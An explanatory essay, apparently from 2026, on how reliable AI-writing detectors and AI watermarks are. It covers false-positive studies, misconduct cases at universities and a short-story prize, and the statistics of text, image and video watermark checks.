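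Results vary widely for an old detector that OpenAI published in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 output. Park and colleagues found that it flagged 93% of the manuscripts, and Jabarian and Imas found that a version of it flagged 95% of their human passages at a threshold of 0.5. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a version flagged only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts. Formal writing is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a 2022 study that Weber-Wulff and colleagues summarise, the same detector gave most human-written scientific abstracts very low AI scores. Some of the results may instead come from misreading the output. The detector gives one probability for "real" and one for "fake", which add up to 100%, so reading the wrong one turns 5% into 95%. That is only a guess, but knowing which detector produced a result is not enough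 to know its error rate.

Chambers and Kelley also tried a free detection website, and its scores matched those from OpenAI's detector to two decimal places. The site probably runs the same model, so a teacher who gets matching results from both may not have independent confirmation.

### Which human writing is most at risk?

Short texts cause trouble for every detector. Many rely on an average over the words, which varies about three times as much from text to text at 50 words as at 500. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, false-positive rates on product reviews of about 80 words were 2.4% for GPTZero, 1.7% for Originality.ai and 0.5% for Pangram. No commercial detector exceeded 1% on news, novels or résumés. On passages under 50 words, the rates reached 3.3% for GPTZero and 2.5% for Pangram, while Originality.ai refused to score some of them.

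Those figures partly reflect loose thresholds. For each genre, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. For Pangram on restaurant reviews, that threshold was 0.002, so a review that scored 0.2% counted as AI. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passage of any length in the main corpus. Companies can also try to limit false alarms by refusing short texts. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin doubled its minimum length from 150 to 300 words within two months of launching its detector.

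Users who treat a "Mixed" verdict or a low-confidence result as a detection unknowingly loosen the threshold. In the admissions data, this raised both detectors' false-positive rates severalfold.

Leftover text in a file can also trigger a flag. Before their main analysis, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, headers and essay questions from the applicants' files. This changed the result for 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of which switched from AI to non-AI. AI may have written parts of some of those essays, but the cleaning affected far more essays than the 0.1% to 0.3% that GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged afterwards. An instructor who uploads a whole assignment sheet with the student's answer may cause the same kind of error.

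The evidence on second-language writers has changed since 2023. Isley and colleagues found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. About half of the applicants came from institutions outside the United States, but they were applying to a competitive master's program taught in English, and students with weaker English might fare worse. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The researchers attribute the gap to heavier use of AI among international applicants, so a higher flag rate for international students is not by itself evidence of bias.

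Smaller and cheaper detectors may still do badly. In *False Positives in AI Writing Detection*, Bendo (2026) ran ten argumentative essays by Filipino undergraduates through ZeroGPT and Copyleaks in October 2025. The instructor had compared the essays with the students' earlier in-class writing to check that the students had written them. Bendo reports that each detector flagged five essays, although the paper's own list shows only four for Copyleaks. The two detectors agreed on only one flagged essay. Ten essays are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, since five flags out of ten are compatible with rates from 19% to 81%. But if all ten essays were human-written, the results are enough to rule out a rate near 1% for ZeroGPT on these essays.

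Autistic students have described false accusations and suspect that their formal or repetitive style is the cause. Chambers and Kelley looked for such an effect by comparing Reddit posts from autism forums with posts from general forums. The old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of the autism forum posts and 1.5% of the general forum posts. The autism forum posts were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers cut about 33,000 longer posts to exactly 300 words and ran the test again. The detector still flagged more of the autism forum posts, 1.7% compared with 1.2%.

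That amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts, for unclear reasons. The posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others, so the usual explanation for bias does not fit. The researchers could not verify who was autistic, and some posts were recent enough for AI to have written them. The main limitation is that they tested a detector from 2019, so the study does not show whether GPTZero, Turnitin or Pangram has the same bias.

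Formulaic writing is a weaker risk factor for false flags than people often suppose, at least with the best detectors. Résumés follow a rigid pattern, but in a study by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the human-written ones, and Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%. Epoch AI ran 165 human passages of scientific writing through three detectors and got one false flag. Most of the detectors' errors in this genre were missed AI imitations.

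### Essays that a person and an AI wrote together

All the false-positive rates above come from texts that researchers treated as entirely human, but many student essays mix human and AI work. A student might write an essay in Vietnamese and have a chatbot translate it into English. The argument, examples and paragraph order are hers, but the chatbot chose nearly every English word. Another student might ask a chatbot for an argument and an outline, then write every sentence himself. "Was this AI-written?" has no single answer for either essay, because it could refer to the ideas or the words. A history teacher may care most about the ideas, and an English composition teacher about the words.

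A text detector analyzes only the words, so it is more likely to flag the translated essay than the outlined one, regardless of what the teacher cares about. GPTZero's "AI" category includes human-written text that AI has rewritten, so flagging an essay that AI has heavily reworked is correct by the company's definition, though the student might reasonably call it a false accusation. Calculating a false-positive rate for such essays requires first deciding whether flagging them is correct.

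Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict cap on false positives, partly because a detector would then be unlikely to flag someone who used AI only to correct grammar. This is plausible, since light corrections leave most of the wording unchanged. But they did not test any AI-corrected essays, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Atamhenwan's study did include mixed essays, and Turnitin's percentages for them were consistently wrong. Times Higher Education reports that the scores were often too high when chatbots had written 15% to 40% of the words, and always too low when they had written 70% or more. Overestimates matter more to students. If a 2,000-word essay contains 400 words of AI text and scores 35%, Turnitin has attributed about 300 of the student's own words to AI. The usual false-positive rate excludes this error because the essay does contain AI text. Turnitin hides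 scores below 20%, which may explain some of the overestimates, since any score it shows for an essay with 15% AI text must be too high.

Turnitin replied that its scores did rise with the amount of AI text, and that a small set of artificially mixed documents might not represent real student work. Both points are fair. The scores could help an instructor tell light AI use from heavy use, but an academic penalty that depends on the exact percentage would rely on a number the study found unreliable.

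Professional editing can also change a detector's result. Park and colleagues compared detector scores for the same manuscripts before and after editing by Wordvice, whose editors may use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. After editing, the share of pre-ChatGPT manuscripts flagged by the detector MAGE fell from 17% to 8%, while the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32%. Heavier editing generally moved each detector's scores further in the same direction, though the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how much scores changed. The study tested only free detectors, not commercial ones. Even so, a student whose score changes between drafts has not necessarily used AI.

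Hao writes that no general method can reliably identify essays of mixed origin, but describes one that works when the essay questions are fixed. Test organisers have an AI write many essays on each question, for example 200, and look for long overlaps with a candidate's essay. An instructor can point to a matching passage, which is easier to examine and dispute than a score. The method is impractical for ordinary coursework because the topics are too varied to generate comparison essays in advance.

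### Asking a chatbot to check an essay

Instructors sometimes paste an essay into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. In an early experiment, which Weber-Wulff and colleagues criticise, Khalil and Er gave ChatGPT 50 essays that it had generated, and it identified 46 of them (92%) as AI-written. This does not show that the method works, because the experiment included no human essays, and a chatbot that called every essay AI-written would have scored 100%.

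Asking a chatbot "Did you write this?" remains a bad test, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it wrote for other users and can only guess from the style. Asking it whether a text looks AI-written is a different task, and in tests by Desai and colleagues, the best models of 2026 did this as well as dedicated detectors.

That result applies to particular models with a fixed prompt. An instructor may be using an older or cheaper model, may not know which model the website uses, and may ask a leading question such as "Which parts of this did AI write?" A different model or prompt can have a very different false-positive rate, and unlike companies that sell detectors, chatbot providers usually publish no error rate for this use. Before relying on a chatbot, an instructor could give it a few dozen essays that students wrote by hand in class, using the same prompt each time, and count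 the false flags. If it flagged none of 30 essays, its false-positive rate could still be almost 10%, but a model that wrongly flags a third of human essays would almost certainly flag at least one of them.

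## What happens when a score becomes an accusation?

A flag on a student's essay usually starts a procedure in which the instructor talks to the student and reports the case, an officer or panel decides it, and the student can appeal. Someone at any stage could notice that the flag was false, but if each person relies on the one before, nobody checks the score.

### One essay at Adelphi University

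The best-documented example is that of Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York. The court ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), gives the dates. On 7 November 2024 Newby handed in an essay for a world civilization course, after getting help from a tutor in the university's support program for autistic students. Ten days later he received a zero.

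Newby met his professor on 20 November. The professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative AI features, to write the essay. According to Newby's petition, he said no. The professor filed a misconduct report the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and recording that Newby denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly. Newby sent in written objections, along with results from two detectors his parents had tried, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's own, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

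On 3 December the academic integrity officer told Newby that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and on 7 December the same officer rejected the appeal.

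On 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby an advisor of his choice, ignored the two contrary detector results, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin was right. Newsday reports that in court papers Adelphi called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and said the professor had also drawn on the essay's content and ten years of grading. The family's detectors disagreed with Turnitin, but their results weren't conclusive either. The parents chose which detectors to run, and a clean result is weak evidence if a detector misses a lot of AI text.

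### Nothing to look up

When plagiarism software reports a match, it also identifies the source, so the student, the instructor and the panel can compare the two texts. An AI detector flags text because its wording resembles AI writing in general, so they have no original document to compare it with.

Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes the case of a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University. Turnitin flagged 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the essay again, without the highlighting.

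Other signs of AI use, such as invented references, can be checked. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose reference list contained AI-generated errors. He said they had crept in when he asked ChatGPT to reorganize the list, and he produced an earlier version without them. The university still found fraud, partly because the main text cited three sources missing from the list, which it believed were invented. The judge at the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, searched for the three sources himself and found a matching publication for each, and the court cleared the student. It was less lenient with two other students whose cases it decided at about the same time.

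The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over an exam he took in August 2024, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel did not rely on detector evidence. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam and to inconsistent testimony, all of which a court can review. It also credited the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, which is about as hard to check as a detector's flag.

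### The demand for proof

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university in its *Casework note*. The university should give the student all the relevant evidence, including detector reports, and weigh the detector's result against other information.

In practice, the student often has to disprove the accusation. ACU staff emailed students asking for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, a practice the university says it has since dropped. One nursing student, whom Bergin calls Madeleine, had to explain in writing why she might have been suspected. ACU took six months to clear her. Meanwhile, her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

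Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* already told staff not to refer a case on Turnitin's flag alone. The broadcaster ABC, Bergin's employer, obtained emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the flag anyway. Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence.

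Drafts and notes can help clear a student, but their absence proves little. Suppose 60% of honest students and 30% of those who used a chatbot could produce convincing drafts. Producing them would halve the odds that a student used AI, while failing to produce them would multiply the odds by only 1.75 (70% ÷ 40%). A student who writes in one sitting and keeps no notes would look slightly more suspicious for reasons unrelated to AI.

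A student accused of using AI can also be punished for how they respond to requests for proof. At Yale, a teaching assistant thought an executive MBA student's exam answers too "long and elaborate", and a professor then ran the students' answers through GPTZero, according to the lawsuit summarized in Poets&Quants' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension*. If the suspicion and the flag were both responses to the same polished prose, they may be one piece of evidence counted twice. eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026) describes the hearing, where the student, Thierry Rignol, said he had written his answers in Apple Pages. The committee asked for the file afterwards, and he sent it within an hour. When the committee also asked him to return so that it could examine his laptop, he asked whether the following week would work. That evening he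 got a letter saying he was liable for "not being forthcoming", and Yale suspended him for a year before the committee had ruled on whether he used AI. In late November 2024, the committee decided that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

### Hearings and appeals

A hearing ought to bring in new evidence, such as the student's own account of the work. A case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. After Turnitin flagged the work of an international student who was not a native English speaker, the university called them to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. The student said they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. It made the student retake the module and lowered their overall degree mark by 10%.

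The OIA read the full transcript and found no such admission. The university's procedures also called for asking students for notes and drafts, but the university had not considered any. The evidence did not support the AI charge, but the OIA upheld a separate finding of collusion because a tutor had given more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

In another case, the OIA upheld a complaint by an autistic student who had received a zero. The panel had compared the essay with the student's other work but had not shared some of that evidence, and it hadn't properly considered the student's planning notes. The student pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

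The OIA has also ruled on a complaint from an MBA student that a detector had found AI-generated text in feedback on their dissertation. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025), the OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked than to the detector. Accused students could reasonably ask for their own accounts to get the same weight.

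Appeals in the United States have mostly concerned procedure. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells essay help, lists six lawsuits: one win for a student (Newby), two for institutions, and three pending, including Rignol's. No court in the list had ruled a detector unlawful. Some disputes are resolved outside court. In October 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reported that a University of Houston-Downtown student had successfully appealed an F over suspected AI use.

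### Universities that switched detectors off

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) gives instructors three reasons: false positives, growing distress among accused students, and students' inability to see the report before their instructor does.

The memo says that Turnitin probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written assessments in the fall of 2024. The university projected this number by taking 1% of the 148,547 assessments it ran through the detector that semester. That rate is the lower end of the 1–2% false-positive rate it attributes to Turnitin. Like the Vanderbilt estimate, the calculation treats every assessment as human-written.

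Davis also reports that 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards in 2023–2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result. This figure measures how often instructors relied on a flag alone, not how often the flags were wrong.

Other universities acted for similar reasons. Oregon State University disabled the detector in September 2023 after several months of testing, and its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* lists the frequency of false positives among the problems. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that the University of Waterloo followed in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) describes switching the detector off from January 2026 as a way of "fostering trust and clarity".

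The University of New England in Australia turned off its AI detector in February 2026 because its assessments no longer depended on it. The university had divided them into learning tasks, in which students may use AI freely, and assurance tasks, which students complete under controlled conditions.

Some universities keep the detector but limit its role. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says that a result can't be the only evidence for an allegation, and that staff may ask students for drafts or a conversation. Investigating takes staff time, and a tutor told UMSU, the university's student union, that tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay, which leaves little room for it.

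Accusations also occur at universities that have no detector. In a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan, the student's complaint names no commercial detector. It alleges that the instructor gave an AI the student's own outline and treated the resemblance between the AI's text and the student's as proof. Davis warns that even human experts can wrongly identify 4% or more of human texts as AI-written.

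### What instructors lose

Some Washington State faculty objected to the cancellation in a faculty senate forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. When the detector flagged an essay, they had compared it with the student's earlier writing or double-checked other signs. University rules already banned using a flag as the only evidence, so they thought the memo's arguments mostly applied to a misuse. They also asked how the university had measured student distress. They were most concerned about online courses and writing-heavy programs, which can't easily move to in-person assessment.

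This argument is good if instructors check further, because a false flag then takes up some of their time and perhaps leads to an awkward conversation. But in the ACU and Adelphi cases, instructors and officials went straight from the flag to an allegation.

Conversations sometimes produce admissions. In one OIA case, a university called a student to a viva because of concerns about their dissertation, and the student said that AI had helped write it, which they had not declared on the required form. The university gave a zero, and the OIA found the decision reasonable. There is no mention of a detector in the summary, so the case is better evidence for the usefulness of vivas than for that of detector flags.

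Doing nothing also harms students who do their own work and anyone who relies on a degree. According to UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026), Turnitin also reported that 10% of these submissions contained more than 80% AI-written content. UTS cautions that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. Still, a university that ignored such figures would have little idea what its essays were measuring. It would learn more from in-person exams and vivas, but Aformeziem, who wants universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence, concedes that these assessments take more staff time per student.

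### Writing with a detector in mind

Honest writers can prepare for false flags by recording how they work. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes a lawyer who advises students to keep their search histories and a record of their edits. It also describes a law student whose university dropped the case against her because she had extensive records of the eight weeks she spent on a legal brief. Curtin recommends that students use Grammarly's Authorship function, which records how a document was written. Grammarly also sells a writing assistant that can get students accused and a detector that Newby's parents used to defend him.

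Other students may change their prose. The Melbourne tutor complained that detectors treat small inconsistencies as signs of human writing, although careful writers try to remove them. Students worried about being flagged therefore have a reason to leave them in.

One small study, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), has tested how a warning about AI detection affects writers. In it, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, and all of them could use a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their submission, and nine did not. The warned writers spent an average of 693 seconds on each piece, compared with 571 for the others, and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. But most writers in both groups pasted in its text nearly word for word.

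Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. Over 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Tabach calls this statistically significant, but the test treats every comparison as independent, even though the judges saw the same 41 texts repeatedly. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, the overall figure falls to 52%. If judges saw all the warned texts about equally often, roughly 1,800 comparisons would remain, and the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level, even by Tabach's own test.

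The experiment gives only weak evidence that a warning makes writing seem more human. Its writers faced no penalty, and nearly all of them used AI, so it can't show how a warning affects a student who writes unaided and fears a false accusation.

### Suspicion in publishing

Publishing has fewer procedures than a university, and accusations against writers may begin in public. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize drew 7,806 entries in 2026. According to The Free Press, readers and then a five-judge panel cut these to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, whose stories appeared in the magazine *Granta*. On 18 May a writer posted on X that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", looked AI-generated. Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026) recounts that another user ran the story through Pangram, which flagged it as 100% AI-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in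 the code* (2026) describes a colleague alerting its writer the same day to allegations circulating on Bluesky.

Neither *Granta* nor the foundation behind the prize reached a conclusion. Feedbagel's *AI authorship allegations cast doubt on Commonwealth short story prize winner* quotes *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing: "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know". Other regional winners faced similar allegations.

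Pangram's verdict is much stronger evidence than most of the flags in the university cases, because the detector flagged none of the 495 passages by published authors in Epoch AI's test. It is less clear how well the detector avoids false alarms on literary prose from the Caribbean. The verdict was also not an independent check on the first reader's suspicion, since both were based on the style.

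Organizers could screen every entry before judging, but the false-positive rate matters a lot. In a contest of this size, a 1% rate would mean wrongly flagging up to 78 human writers, while a 0.01% rate would probably mean flagging none or one.

Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors are turning to detectors to weed out machine-generated submissions, and that some writers who say they were falsely accused don't know what triggered the result. Unlike a student, a writer whose story is rejected after a flag usually has no right to a hearing and may never learn that the editor used a detector.

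## What does a watermark check prove?

The detectors behind those accusations estimate whether a text resembles AI writing, while a watermark reader checks for a signal that one company's generator deliberately added. A hit therefore points to particular tools, and for text, anyone with the key can calculate how often a hit would occur by chance. A hit can be very strong evidence, but only that a tool that adds the watermark was involved in making the file.

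### Counting words from a secret list

A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark is hidden in word choices like this one.

In the simplest design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word or words to choose a fixed share of its vocabulary. It makes those words slightly more probable, picks a word, and then chooses a new list for the next position. The list has to keep changing because people might notice the favored words on a permanent list, and the watermark reader would flag anyone who happened to use them often.

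Someone with the key can rebuild the list for every position and count how many of the text's words were on their lists. A person writing without the key hits the lists only by chance. The test compares the actual count with the count that chance would give:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of words in the text, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each list, and g is the number of words that were on their lists. About γT words would be on their lists by chance alone. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually is from γT by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

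In a 200-word text, with a quarter of the vocabulary on each list, chance would put about 50 words on the lists, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the count is 80, z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. On a bell curve, unmarked text would score at least that high about once in 2 million times. The bell curve understates this probability so far from the average, and adding up the exact probabilities gives about 1 in 450,000.

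The watermark key doesn't depend on anyone's writing habits, so the error rate should be about the same for a novelist, a schoolchild and someone writing in a second language. Writing habits do affect classifiers, which is why several detectors from 2023 did so badly on essays by non-native speakers.

But the score depends heavily on the text's length. If 40% of the words are on their lists, z is 4.9 for 200 words and 9.8 for 800, but only 2.4 for 50. An unmarked 50-word text would score at least that high about 1.4% of the time.

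### Why repeated phrases cause false alarms

The formula treats every word as an independent draw. But the same key and preceding words always produce the same list, so a repeated phrase gets the same result each time.

Suppose a person writes a 200-word document by repeating one 50-word block four times, as in a form with four identical entries. If 20 of the block's words happen to be on their lists, so are their copies, and the total is 80. The formula again gives a z of 4.9 and odds of 1 in 2 million. But the copies add no evidence, so the real chance is that of getting at least 20 hits in 50 words, which is 1.4%, or about 1 in 72.

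Few documents are that repetitive, but legal boilerplate, refrains and long product names have the same effect on a smaller scale. A watermark reader can avoid the problem by counting each distinct sequence of words only once, but it then has less text to check and so misses more marked passages.

### What text watermarks can detect so far

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machines. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey." SynthID-Text calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding words, so each word keeps its usual frequency overall. Someone with the key can then check whether a text's word choices match the ones the key would have produced.

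OpenAI has published detection rates for its watermarking method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the rates for passages about psychology at a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. The last two columns of the table convert these rates into likelihood ratios for whether a passage carries OpenAI's watermark.

| Length of passage | Marked passages caught | A hit multiplies the odds by | No hit multiplies the odds by |
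|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, about 150 words | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens, about 300 words | 95% | 95 | 0.05 |

A hit at this threshold is about as informative as a flag from the middle detector in the earlier base-rate table, which multiplied the odds by 90. It is far weaker evidence than a z of 4.9, because a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to a z of about 2.3. OpenAI could require a higher z, but it would miss more watermarked passages.

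Even ordinary revision weakens the signal. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%. At the same false-positive rate, failing to find a mark in such a text multiplies the odds that it was watermarked by 0.84, so a negative result is almost no evidence against a watermark.

Watermarks are also weaker in subjects that allow little choice of wording. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics. Anthropic explains that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the choice of word can't carry a watermark. Computer code generally carries less of a watermark than prose for the same reason.

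The mark depends on which words the model chose, regardless of who had the ideas. If the student in the earlier example uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate her Vietnamese essay into English, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. If she writes in English and asks Claude to fix only the grammar, its few corrections may not contain enough of the mark to detect. Anthropic says a hit can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A hit may therefore show that she used Claude without showing that she broke a rule.

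Few instructors can run these checks yet. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Anthropic offers detection to eligible organizations in a private preview. After Anthropic's August announcement, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the company had published no false-positive or false-negative rates, which a teacher or editor would need to decide how much weight to give a positive result.

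Watermark coverage is also incomplete. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but only from models that support the watermark, and it is still adding support to older models. OpenAI is introducing its watermark in the EU for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Elsewhere, OpenAI marks text only if a business customer using its programming interface turns the watermark on.

### Marks in pictures, video and sound

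Google introduced SynthID, its watermark for AI-made media, in 2023. In the image version, one program spreads a pattern that people can't see through the picture, and a second program tests for it. Google trained the two programs together so that the pattern would usually survive resizing, compression and color changes.

A picture has no list of words to count, so there is no simple formula for the chance of a false hit. Google has to measure it by running the watermark reader on unmarked files. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 files without a false hit. Those files would also have to resemble the ones people upload, including phone pictures that have passed through several apps.

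Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes three possible results. The table sets out what each one supports.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | A participating tool made or edited at least part of the file | How much the tool changed, and whether the scene is real |
| No watermark found | It is somewhat less likely that a participating tool made the file | Whether another AI tool made it, or a person faked it by hand |
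| Unclear | Almost nothing | Whether the image was too simple to carry a mark, or the edit too small |

A genuine news photograph with a lamp post removed by Google's AI may get the same "made or edited" result as a scene the AI generated entirely. For video, Gemini, Google's chatbot, lists the parts where it found the mark, but Google cautions that the mark may not run through the whole of each part.

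Google's help page overstates what a clean result means. It says that if the check finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. But the same page says that a minor edit may not carry a detectable mark, and that the mark can disappear after many alterations. People can also remove marks from AI-made files or forge them on genuine ones.

A bigger limitation is that many generators add no mark that the watermark reader can detect. Suppose a fact-checker thinks a picture is as likely as not to be AI-made, and 30% of AI pictures carry a mark that the reader would find. A clean result lowers the probability that the picture is AI-made from 50% to only 41%. If 90% of AI pictures carried such a mark, a clean result would lower it to 9%. A "no watermark found" result can therefore be nearly worthless or quite informative, depending on how many companies add marks the reader can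 detect.

The result also depends on the checker. According to the help page, Gemini can recognize only marks from Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted SynthID. OpenAI began adding SynthID marks to images in May 2026 and runs its own verification page. Gemini may therefore fail to detect the SynthID mark in a picture made with ChatGPT.

A clean result also doesn't show that a picture matches its caption. A real photograph of a flood in another country ten years ago carries no watermark, even if it is captioned as a current local flood.

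### A hospital picture

In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. He had gone to hospital in June after an emergency call, and people were speculating about his health. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* emphasizes that the mark had survived screenshots as people shared the picture across platforms.

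The SynthID watermark tied the picture to a tool that adds such marks. A classifier might also have flagged the picture, but its users would have had to take the score on trust. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes the case as an unusual real-world demonstration of SynthID. The case was probably not the first, since The Intercept had reported in January that SynthID exposed a fake picture of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

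Even in the McConnell case, the mark alone did not prove that the scene was invented, because a real hospital photograph retouched with Google's AI could have carried the same mark. To rule that out, a fact-checker needs other evidence, such as a search that turns up no original.

### Errors in the chatbot between the user and the mark

A user can get the wrong answer even when the watermark reader works correctly. For most of 2026, Google's standalone SynthID checker was open only to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers, so many people asked Gemini instead. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot checks for the mark and uses its own reasoning to write a reply. That reply can be wrong if the chatbot doesn't run the check, misreports the result or adds a guess.

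In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories caught Gemini misreporting results. *Warning* describes how Schenk had Gemini create a picture of a robot and animate it into a video, then prepared a real photograph and a real video of a human fact-checker. He opened four chats, uploading the real file first in two of them and the AI file first in the other two, and asked whether each file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, so it cleared two AI files and flagged two real ones.

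Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the error with other files. It also occurred when the first file was a picture and the second a video. On 16 July a Google representative told Lead Stories that the company had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site no longer saw the error in its own tests. Until then, a user who first checked a known real picture to make sure the tool worked would have received a false "no watermark" result for any marked fake checked later in the same chat.

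The Intercept's experience in January is harder to explain. On 22 January the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept reports in *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* that its journalists uploaded the crying picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version to Gemini. Gemini replied that SynthID indicated Google's AI had probably made or altered the crying picture and its copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on that answer.

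Google then said it could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the picture of her crying "an authentic photograph" and described her as looking stoic. Less than an hour later, another attempt produced a reply that cited SynthID and stated that Google's AI had not made the picture.

The "authentic photograph" reply was wrong. The White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not been crying. The reply never mentioned SynthID, so it is evidence about the chatbot but not about the watermark. The other two replies cited the watermark check and contradicted each other. Either there was no mark and Gemini wrongly reported one at first, or there was a mark and the later check missed it. Google never explained the discrepancy. The fault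 that Lead Stories found would not easily account for it, because Gemini's initial reply gave different verdicts on files in the same chat.

The journalists' case that the picture was fake still held, because it also rested on Noem's version and the lawyer's account. Neither of these supported their claim that someone had used Google's AI.

### Real pictures with a mark

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its standalone SynthID Detector to everyone, so people can now check a file without using a chatbot. The site checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and South Korea's Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the detector still can't distinguish a file made by AI from one only edited by AI.

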